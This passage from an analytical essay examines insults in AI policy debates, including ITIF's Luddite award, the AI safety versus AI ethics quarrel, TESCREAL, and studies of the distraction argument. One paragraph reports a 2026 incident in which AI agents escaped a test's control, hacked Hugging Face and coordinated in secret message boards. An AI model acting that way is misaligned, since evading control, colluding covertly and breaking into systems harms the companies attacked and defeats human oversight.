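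The two sides were closer on policy than the award suggests. At the June debate, Atkinson agreed that work on safety precautions should already be happening, and in his 2016 report he asked governments to spend more on making AI safer, more secure and more transparent. He objected to frightening people about AI in public.

### "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites?"

Atkinson answered his own question in the January announcement: "No, of course not." He called Musk and Hawking pioneers of science and technology, and said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research, including safety research. But he complained that they had "given aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse by demonising AI. On this reading, the label describes a statement's effect on the public, regardless of how the speaker feels about technology.

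This is fairer in one respect, because evidence can settle a claim about consequences and nobody has to guess at Hawking's motives. Atkinson has argued this way on other occasions. When Amodei warned about job losses in 2025, Atkinson calculated that losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would equal about six weeks of normal turnover in the labour market. ITIF's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) repeats the calculation. An economist can check the figure and dispute whether the comparison is apt.

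But the concession is inconsistent with the award. ITIF had defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies", and it wrote in its summary of the nominations that neo-Luddites "want to foil technological progress". Both descriptions are about what a person wants, so if Musk and Hawking had no such aim, they did not belong on the list. The campaigners against autonomous weapons fit the definition much better, because they did want to keep a technology out of use.

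Judging a statement by its effect on funding also penalizes accurate warnings, since a true warning can frighten investors as easily as a false one. A doctor who reports a drug's side effects may reduce its sales, but that doesn't make the doctor opposed to medicine. To support its charge, ITIF had to show both that the warnings were unfounded and that they had reduced funding. It argued briefly that they were unfounded, but its announcement named no investor who had pulled out and no budget that had shrunk.

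The press still applied the "Luddite" label to Musk and Hawking. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, and Patel, in *Tech Think Tank Gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Annual 'Luddite Award'*, both quoted the concession, but their headlines named the two men as the winners. Both also misidentified the winning group as the signers of a July 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, whom ITIF had nominated separately. A qualification in the fourth sentence of a press release was unlikely to limit how people used a word in its title.

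### The replies

Three days after the nominations, Russell and Tegmark (2015) published the first substantial reply, *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks whose president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. They pointed out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, founders of computer science and control theory, had also worried about superhuman machines. ITIF's report had also named Bill Gates, and they wrote that if Turing, Wiener, Gates and Musk were Luddites, "then the word has lost its meaning". They denied that the movement for beneficial AI wanted to slow research. On autonomous weapons, they compared the campaigners to the biologists and chemists who supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, after which both sciences flourished.

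Citing famous names is an effective reply to the "Luddite" insult, but it does not show that the warnings were right, since great engineers can be wrong about the future. The award's critics have a better argument, which is that the hardest safety questions might take decades to answer, so work on them should not wait even if advanced AI is far off.

Lewis Perelman attacked such awards in ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* (2016), a blog post published by the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. He compared ITIF's award to the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire used from 1975 to 1988 to ridicule supposedly wasteful public spending. Proxmire often targeted government-funded research, and Ed Catmull, a co-founder of the film studio Pixar, thought the fear of humiliation had discouraged scientists from taking risks. ITIF promotes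 innovation, but its award used a method that critics said harmed innovation. Perelman also rejected the premise that all innovation is good, and asked whether supporters of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty were Luddites too.

His post calls ITIF's labelling ad hominem, meaning that it attacks the speaker instead of the argument, but then does the same to Atkinson. He remarks that Atkinson has, to his knowledge, made no substantive contribution to science or technology, which excludes Atkinson by treating him as someone without the standing to judge.

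Andrew Maynard, who studies technological risk at Arizona State University, was willing to be called a Luddite if it meant asking how a technology might affect people before it spreads. He wrote this in *If Elon Musk is a Luddite, count me in!*, an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Seven years later, Fortune (2023) still used the award to show how far the word's meaning had moved from the skilled textile workers it first described.

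In *Human Compatible*, Russell later wrote that calling the critics Luddites is like accusing nuclear engineers of Luddism when they point out the need to control a fission reaction. He attributed the award to tribalism, in which each side of a debate over technology refuses to concede any point that might help the other. He also turned ITIF's argument about consequences against it, arguing that accidents had done the nuclear industry far more harm than warnings had. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a magazine article adapted from the book, he wrote that from 1991 to 2010 the industry added about a tenth as much net capacity each year as it had just before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

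The figure supports Russell only in part. High construction costs and cheap gas also hurt nuclear power in those years, and the Chernobyl accident did some of its damage by making the public afraid. The comparison with engineers fits someone who wants a reactor with better controls, but not someone who thinks that nobody knows how to control this kind of reactor and that construction should stop. Russell himself came close to the second position. When asked at a 2018 workshop what he would do if he knew that superintelligence would arrive within ten years, he said he would persuade developers to hold off building machines that act on their own in the world, and to build a system that only answers questions in the meantime.

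### How safety advocates disown the label

The simplest way to reject the Luddite label is to declare enthusiasm for technology. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced an open letter that AI researchers signed in January 2015. It asked for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. Amodei took a similar approach in 2025 when he complained about being called a doomer and described a cure that came too late for his father.

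A more developed answer is differential technological development, which Bostrom introduced in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing down those that endanger them. Bostrom reasoned that if science continues, somebody will eventually build most of what can be built, so permanent bans are unlikely to hold. The order in which technologies arrive is easier to change. A world that has fast vaccine production before engineered viruses become easy to make is safer than one where the order is reversed, even though both end up with the same technologies.

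Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which distinguishes technologies that make another technology safer, technologies that defend against its misuse, and substitutes that bring similar benefits at lower risk, such as low-emission energy. Someone who holds this view can consistently call for more of some technologies and less of others.

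The two kinds are hard to tell apart. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a method for training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. The method was meant to make systems do what people want, but it also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell, which intensified the race to build stronger ones.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a more popular form in *My techno-optimism* (November 2023). A month earlier, the investor Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto for unrestrained technological growth, and some of its admirers called themselves "e/acc", for effective accelerationists. Buterin proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation, democracy and differential development. He wanted faster work on technologies such as vaccines,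 clean indoor air, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true online. He stressed decentralisation because an authority with the power to decide which technologies go ahead could also become a danger.

Even d/acc allows for slowing AI down. In a follow-up essay of January 2025, Buterin suggested legal liability for AI harms and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Many people who use "decel" as an insult would apply it to that proposal despite the d/acc label.

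### What disowning gains, and for whom

ITIF was not persuaded. When the Future of Life Institute organised another open letter in 2020, urging the European Union not to weaken its planned AI rules, ITIF's *EU Policymakers Should Ignore AI Concern Trolls* (2020) called the signers' professed support for AI "a popular tactic". It added that if they really thought AI so dangerous, they should ask governments to stop all funding of AI research at universities. No statement of enthusiasm could have satisfied ITIF, because it treated supporters with reservations as "concern trolls", people who fake sympathy in order to obstruct, and would have called open opponents neo-Luddites.

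ITIF was right that professing enthusiasm is easy and proves little. People's requests are better evidence, and those can change. In December 2015, Russell and Tegmark wrote that the goal was not to slow AI research. In March 2023, they and Musk signed an open letter from Tegmark's institute, asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They were requesting a pause in one line of work, which is far from hostility to technology in general, but by then ITIF's definition of a Luddite fitted them better than it had in 2015.

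Disowning the label may work better with officials and journalists who have not made up their minds. It also harms other people, because saying "I am no Luddite" does not challenge the category itself. Russell and Tegmark praised ITIF's "distinguished record" of opposing policies based on ignorance of technology, and asked it to stop attacking "expert scientists and engineers". Patel thought some other nominees deserved the prize more. Perelman defended the AI researchers but called worries about genetically modified crops and vaccines unsubstantiated or bogus. His distinction was defensible because he appealed to scientific evidence and wanted critics to answer errors without name-calling. The other two defences relied more on who the accused were.

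A defence based on one's inventions does little for a warehouse worker who objects to surveillance on the job and has invented nothing, or for AI ethics researchers. Atkinson's 2016 report listed algorithmic bias, the loss of privacy and mass unemployment as "myths" alongside human extinction, but someone who studies biased software cannot rebut a charge of technophobia by citing Musk's rockets. The defence also excludes people who want a particular technology stopped, some of whom have since proudly called themselves Luddites.

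### AI safety research from 2015 to 2017

AI safety grew as a field after January 2016, which suggests that the label did not seriously damage its standing. In June 2016 Amodei, then at Google, and colleagues there and elsewhere published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned general worries into engineering problems that researchers could test. In August, Russell opened a research centre at Berkeley with about $5.5 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American funder. A conference at Asilomar in California produced a list of principles for AI in January 2017, and Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI that March.

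Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) reports that many economists had come to take fears of technological unemployment seriously. This surprised its author, who had assumed that economists still dismissed such fears as the Luddite fallacy. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treated the existence of *Human Compatible* as proof that top scientists considered AI safety worth a book.

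None of this shows that the award was harmless or that it helped. Much of the growth had begun before ITIF chose its nominees. Musk had given $10 million for safety research early in 2015, the Leverhulme Foundation had followed with $15 million, and OpenAI had started in December with pledges of $1 billion, of which it eventually received only a fraction. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller in 2014. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, which made rapid progress in AI look real. The field might have grown faster without the label, or the publicity might have brought it a few supporters. Perelman, writing within weeks of the result, thought the awards had attracted little attention. If so, they had little effect either way.

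ITIF had warned that frightening talk would erode support for AI, but in 2019 Russell wrote that the field had received more money in the previous five years than in its entire history before that. Perhaps investment would have been higher still if Musk had not talked about "summoning the demon", but to show this ITIF would need evidence that investors or governments held back because of what he said.

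## AI safety against AI ethics: who speaks for the real risks

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) set off the best-known quarrel between the AI safety and AI ethics camps. Published in March 2023, it called for laboratories to stop training their strongest systems for six months, publicly and verifiably, and for governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. It also called for independent audits, new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm. Its opening questions were about propaganda and lost jobs, which ethics researchers had studied for years, followed by questions about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

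The first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and Angelina McMillan-Major. They argued that a language model strings together likely sequences of words without understanding them, and that readers supply the meaning. They also warned that such models absorb prejudice from text on the web and use a great deal of energy. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team, and both were out of the company within months of a dispute over the paper.

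The four did not welcome the citation. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted a story about AI that suited the institute's supporters. She called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". In a joint statement, the four supported a few of the letter's proposals, including watermarks, but complained that fear of imaginary digital minds overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to focus on what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data without consent.

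Tegmark, speaking for the institute, replied that a writer who cites a paper claims its support only for the sentence with the citation. That defence fails because the sentence was about the risks of AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence", while the paper's main point was that people wrongly see intelligence in fluent text.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom the letter also cited, had a different objection. She had co-written a paper arguing that existing AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing people's decisions. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". Her work belongs to both camps, which is a reason not to see them as divided between present and future risks.

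No laboratory paused. Neither the AI safety camp nor the AI ethics camp called the other Luddites, since both wanted AI companies to do less of something. They disagreed about which risks are real and who is competent to judge, and each has its own way of dismissing the other as unserious.

### The distraction argument

The ethics camp's main charge, the distraction argument, is older than ChatGPT. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* in 2016 that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use. In a June 2023 editorial, the journal's editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

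The case for putting present harms first is strongest where researchers have measured a harm and know how to reduce it. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The companies then reduced those errors, which shows that attention to a present harm can bring quick results. Time that regulators spend on hypothetical superintelligence leaves them less time for problems like this one.

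*Big bang, low bar* defends the opposite priority with a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The rule is sound, but it shows only that extinction deserves some attention, not how much or which other concerns should get less.

The most careful examination of the distraction argument is by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral, but they set out the reasoning step by step and anyone can check it. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

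- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing for self-regulation.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write laws for future AI.

Another premise is that if these things happen, present harms get less attention. Swoboda and colleagues find most of this unsupported. They think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies dominated theirs by playing risks down. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills against deepfakes but vetoed the bill on catastrophic harm. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

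Their answer on investment is incomplete, because ChatGPT could not have caused earlier events. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is right, fear of powerful AI helped create two of the companies that built it. That supports the claim about hype but not the conclusion about distraction, since investment in AI can rise without anyone neglecting biased software.

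The California laws are better evidence. They show that legislators who were hearing about catastrophe could still act on present harms, although they might have done more without the distraction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer worried about bias may want to clean the training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing for the larger problem.

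Officials have also adopted the argument that doomsday is a distraction, sometimes for purposes its originators did not intend. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks it meant included cyberattacks, terrorist content, child abuse material and disinformation. Most of these are matters for the police and security services. A minister can therefore accept the argument and still ignore the issues Gebru and Bender wanted to discuss, such as labour conditions and discrimination.

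### TESCREAL

The distraction argument concerns the effects of safety advocacy, but Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also criticised its origins. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Supporters of the first four look forward to technology that transforms or surpasses humanity. Rationalism here means an online community devoted to better reasoning, and longtermism is the view that the welfare of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in today's choices.

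*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, introduces the paper in which she and Torres set out the critique. They ask why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They answer that the ideals behind this effort descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the movement's discriminatory attitudes survive among people trying to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps those people escape responsibility for the harm they do now.

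Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. Engineers test a bridge or a medical device against a defined purpose. A system that is supposed to do everything has no such purpose, so nobody can test whether it is safe. They therefore want researchers to build systems for specific tasks.

Some people in the safety camp agree with much of that. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe, because nobody can list every situation it might face or everything it might do. He wants stricter standards of evidence, whereas Gebru and Torres want people to stop trying to build such systems. But they start from nearly the same premise, which supports caution regardless of which camp states it.

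The historical argument is weaker, though it has some evidence behind it. Bostrom's 2002 essay on existential risks, an important text for the safety camp, lists "dysgenic" pressures among the possible threats, although Bostrom thought other developments would overtake them long before they mattered. But an idea's origins do not determine whether it is true, and many of the best-known people warning about AI, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, became concerned while working in mainstream AI research.

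TESCREAL is also a very broad label. It covers both people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and people who want to forbid it, because both take it seriously. The label fairly describes their shared assumptions, but it is a poor guide to what they will ask a government to do. Although the word is used as an insult, Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, reports that Andreessen for a while described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList".

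A week after the *Nature* editorial, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". In Gieryn's terms, this comparison is expulsion, and it resembles the Edinburgh anatomists' charge that Combe had a quasi-religious mission.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes the same circles less polemically. An epistemic culture is the set of habits and institutions a group uses to decide what it knows. They trace how effective altruism, the study of existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, and examine four ways the resulting community spreads its ideas and recruits people: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Someone might read a forum, get advice to work on AI safety, win a prize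 for an essay on it and then publish research that the forum discusses.

This helps explain why members of the community find one another's arguments so convincing. It also makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks, because they have read the same things. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar point, that researchers who left academia's drawbacks behind may also have lost some of its strengths. Independent checking is probably one of them. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. The sample is small and was coded by one person, but even the upper end of his margin of error puts the share of papers citing such a check below 28%.

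But Ahmed and colleagues describe only the AI safety community in depth. They do not show that it is more closed than the AI ethics community, which also has its own conferences, standard texts and shared politics.

### "Capability deniers", "risk deniers" and the wrong experts

The safety camp's complaints about AI ethics are partly about method. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call one of these complaints the scoping argument. An engineer told that a system should be just or inclusive may not know what to change in the code, so critics infer that AI ethics recommendations are too vague to act on. Many lists of principles are that vague, but much of the field's other work is specific, including Buolamwini and Gebru's error rates, which showed companies exactly what to fix.

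A harsher complaint is that ethics researchers refuse to see what AI can do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the label "AI capability deniers" as an example of how safety advocates dismiss these researchers, along with the charge that ethics work is "non-technical" and irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. The label mixes up two claims. Some ethics researchers argue that products on sale often do not work as advertised, which is a finding about those products, and often correct. Others have argued that language models cannot understand or reason at all, and that loss of control is therefore a fantasy, a view that has held up much less well.

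*Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) recounts some of these events in the left-wing American magazine *The Nation*. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell was working when she criticised the pause letter. Investigators later found that some 1,200 agents had coordinated through message boards they had set up in secret. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own agents. After these incidents, nobody can reasonably describe loss of control as purely imaginary. It is also now a present harm with actual victims, so the ethics camp has its own reasons to study it.

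"Denier" is a counter-label that turns the accusation of irrationality back on people who use words like "doomer", and it draws its force from disputes about the climate. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy was writing about "AI risk denialism" by 2021. The comparison with climate denial is only partly fair. People who deny global warming reject a large body of measurements on which nearly all specialists agree. The evidence that agents can evade controls is now similarly solid, and someone who dismisses it deserves a similar label, but forecasts of extinction lack that kind of support. Futrelle quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A person who thinks that number is far too high can still accept every fact about the Hugging Face attack, so rejecting the forecast is not denial.

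Yampolskiy also discounts sceptics by arguing that they have the wrong expertise. Most AI researchers, he argues, specialise in fields such as computer vision or knowledge representation, which does not make them authorities on AI safety, just as writing software does not make someone an authority on computer security. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) set out to test how much such experts know about AI safety.

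Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had written conference papers, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics, and 9% worked on AI safety. He asked about terms including "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and stay switched on. Only 21% said they knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term.

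People who knew AI safety terms tended to worry more. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research.

Ignorance of safety concepts may be the main reason experts dismiss catastrophic risks, but Field's results give this little support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field had respondents read short passages, including one by Stuart Russell on why AI might escape control, and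 their opinions barely changed. If ignorance were the main cause, the reading would probably have had more effect, though a single extract can't teach much. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the fellowship that paid for the study.

The survey's choice of terms introduces a different bias. All four of its safety concepts come from the literature on advanced AI, and none from research on fairness, privacy or labour. If ethics researchers asked safety researchers to define the main measures of algorithmic fairness, they might well find the same ignorance. Field's more anxious respondents also knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a sceptic could question their expertise too. The sample was not hostile to safety concerns. Although 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them,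 and only 17% thought that safety work often wastes time.

Some writers on safety would rather abolish the boundary between safety and ethics. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a simple definition, under which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This would include work on bias and invasions of privacy, although they note that the field's own researchers and organisations often talk as though such work falls outside it. Adopting the definition would end the argument over who does "real" safety. It could equally look like expansion in Gieryn's sense, and ethics researchers might object to having their work reclassified under a rival's name.

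### How separate the camps are

Two large studies have measured the division in published research. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists to find those on safety or ethics and had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written together.

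They then measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of links that join two authors from the same camp. It came to 83.1%. Of the links involving safety authors, 73.5% were to other safety authors, and the figure for ethics authors was 68.2%. The two camps were about equally insular, which is evidence against the claim that the safety community is uniquely so.

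The headline figure probably overstates the separation. Roytburg and Miller label authors by the keywords in their papers, and a joint paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it, so co-authors tend to get the same label automatically. Their comparison with randomly shuffled labels does not remove this effect. In addition, 51% of the authors in the network had work on both sides, but the calculation counts each of them on only one. Every link across the divide must involve at least one of these authors, because a joint paper gives both co-authors work on the same side.

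A small number of people connect the camps. The best-connected 1% of authors, roughly 46 people, appear in 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 90.7%, and they conclude that contact between the fields is fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the top 1% still appeared in 52.9% of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people who connect the whole network, and only a little is specific to the links between safety and ethics.

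Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead examined how researchers in each camp write about the other. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two, then sorted the papers into four modes based on those scores.

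| Mode | What it means | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little or no discussion of the other field | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Puts the other field's concerns beside its own without debating them | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Debates the other field and builds something joint | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Rejects or tries to discredit the other field | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

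Open conflict between AI safety and AI ethics is rare in this literature, despite the dispute over the pause letter. Of the papers with full text available, 95.4% were disengaged and 32 were confrontational. Most ethics papers (75%) and safety papers (60%) never mention the other field.

Researchers may leave a topic out of a paper without being hostile to it or even avoiding it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot distinguish refusing to engage from having no occasion to. Someone who writes about fairness in mortgage lending has no particular reason to bring up rogue agents. The classification is also somewhat rough. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

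Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from ethics. Ethics researchers may be more combative, or they may publish their criticism at conferences while safety researchers post theirs on forums such as LessWrong, which the study does not cover. The study also leaves out social media and open letters, where most of the insults appear. The evidence therefore fits a loud public quarrel among relatively few people, while thousands of other researchers continue their own work and rarely read one another's.

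Differences in method may keep AI safety and AI ethics researchers apart more than dislike does. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 people who work on safety or ethics and interviewed 17. Those with a technical background tended to value research on human subjects less and collaborated across disciplines less often. Most participants came through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so the gap is probably larger across the fields as a whole.

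### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

None of this tests the distraction argument, which is about attention outside the research community. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one form of it in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

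Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about immediate harms and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

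If the distraction argument held for individuals, people who had just read about extinction would have cared less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The table shows the change in their average ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, because dozens of tests will produce some apparent effects by chance.

| Rating, after reading about existential risk | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
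|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28, clear | not asked | +0.25, clear |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18, clear | not asked | +0.12, unclear after correction |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36, unclear after correction | +0.07, no effect |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, no effect |

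The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, and in most comparisons did not make them less worried about anything else. In every group, participants thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The exception is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction. A critic of the safety camp could fairly cite it, but the rating rose slightly in Study 3, which was larger and used the same question. Based on the published figures, a true fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale could have gone undetected in Study 3, but probably not a much bigger one.

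Safety advocates quickly treated the question as settled. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, said that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". The same post objected to how Hoes had announced the result. She had written on social media that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom", which mocked the safety camp's central concern while reporting a finding that disproved a charge against it.

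The experiments do not support so broad a conclusion. Participants saw a handful of headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the distraction argument concerns years of coverage. More importantly, participants could rate every risk nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose a subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of humanlike AI, treats the result as evidence only against distraction in individual minds. Distraction could still affect institutional agendas, funding and the attention of regulators.

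Institutions do seem to choose between the two sets of concerns. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues consider that natural, because climate summits likewise put warming ahead of air pollution, but when a summit's agenda is fixed, one subject can displace another. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which narrowed officials' work. But a new American administration hostile to work on bias had just taken office, and Britain wanted good relations with it, so politics explains the change at least as well as fear of extinction does.

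Other claims of neglect turn out to be wrong. Roytburg and Miller write that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias, but the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which they cite, has a section on it. To show that existential risk distracted policymakers, someone would need to measure how committees, regulators and ministers spent their time before and after it became prominent, and compare that with countries where it did not. Claims about funding need separate evidence, because a few donors and governments decide most grants and their priorities need not follow public opinion.

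### What outsiders gain from the quarrel

Those who want neither camp's rules are best placed to benefit from the dispute, because each camp has given them a respectable reason to ignore the other. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and that he doubted the more futuristic predictions. Gebru might have said much the same, but Meta was developing powerful models itself, and critics had long accused it of causing the present harms that Clegg now wanted to put first. A company in that position can answer a proposal about catastrophic risk by pointing to bias, then dismiss a proposal about bias as a minor matter that is holding back innovation.

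It is harder to show that the quarrel has made such dismissals more effective. ITIF listed both algorithmic bias and human extinction among its "myths" in 2016, years before the pause letter. Companies that oppose regulation also have arguments about cost and foreign competition that don't depend on either camp. In October 2023, Andreessen's manifesto listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemies, so he evidently rejected both without relying on either camp's criticism of the other.

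The quarrel may even make it harder for outsiders to dismiss proposals that both camps support. Safety and ethics researchers are plainly not a single clique, so their agreement on particular measures carries more weight than it would if an official could discount it as groupthink. Both camps wanted watermarks and stronger regulators in March 2023, even while they were denouncing each other. That October the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, published a joint letter asking for three American policies against both current and future harms. Opponents could not dismiss those policies simply by saying that the real risks lay elsewhere.

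## The "doomer" and "decel" labels and California's SB 1047

"Doomer" and "decel" came into the AI debate from internet slang. By the summer of 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from AI, were calling its supporters doomers. The governor vetoed the bill that September but signed a milder law on the same subject a year later, so the case offers some evidence of how much effect the labels had.

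### Where the words came from

"Doomer" first meant someone who had lost hope over problems such as overpopulation, the end of cheap oil or ecological collapse. When people apply the word to AI, it still suggests despair as much as a forecast. Accelerationists use "decel" for their opponents, and Studio Dirt lists it beside "safetycels", meaning people who put safety first. The "-cel" ending recalls "incel", a word for lonely and resentful men.

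These accelerationists called their movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user known as Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. He and another pseudonymous user, bayeslord, published the movement's principles that July, arguing that competition and free markets turn faster technological progress into benefits for everyone, and that attempts to steer the process from above do harm.

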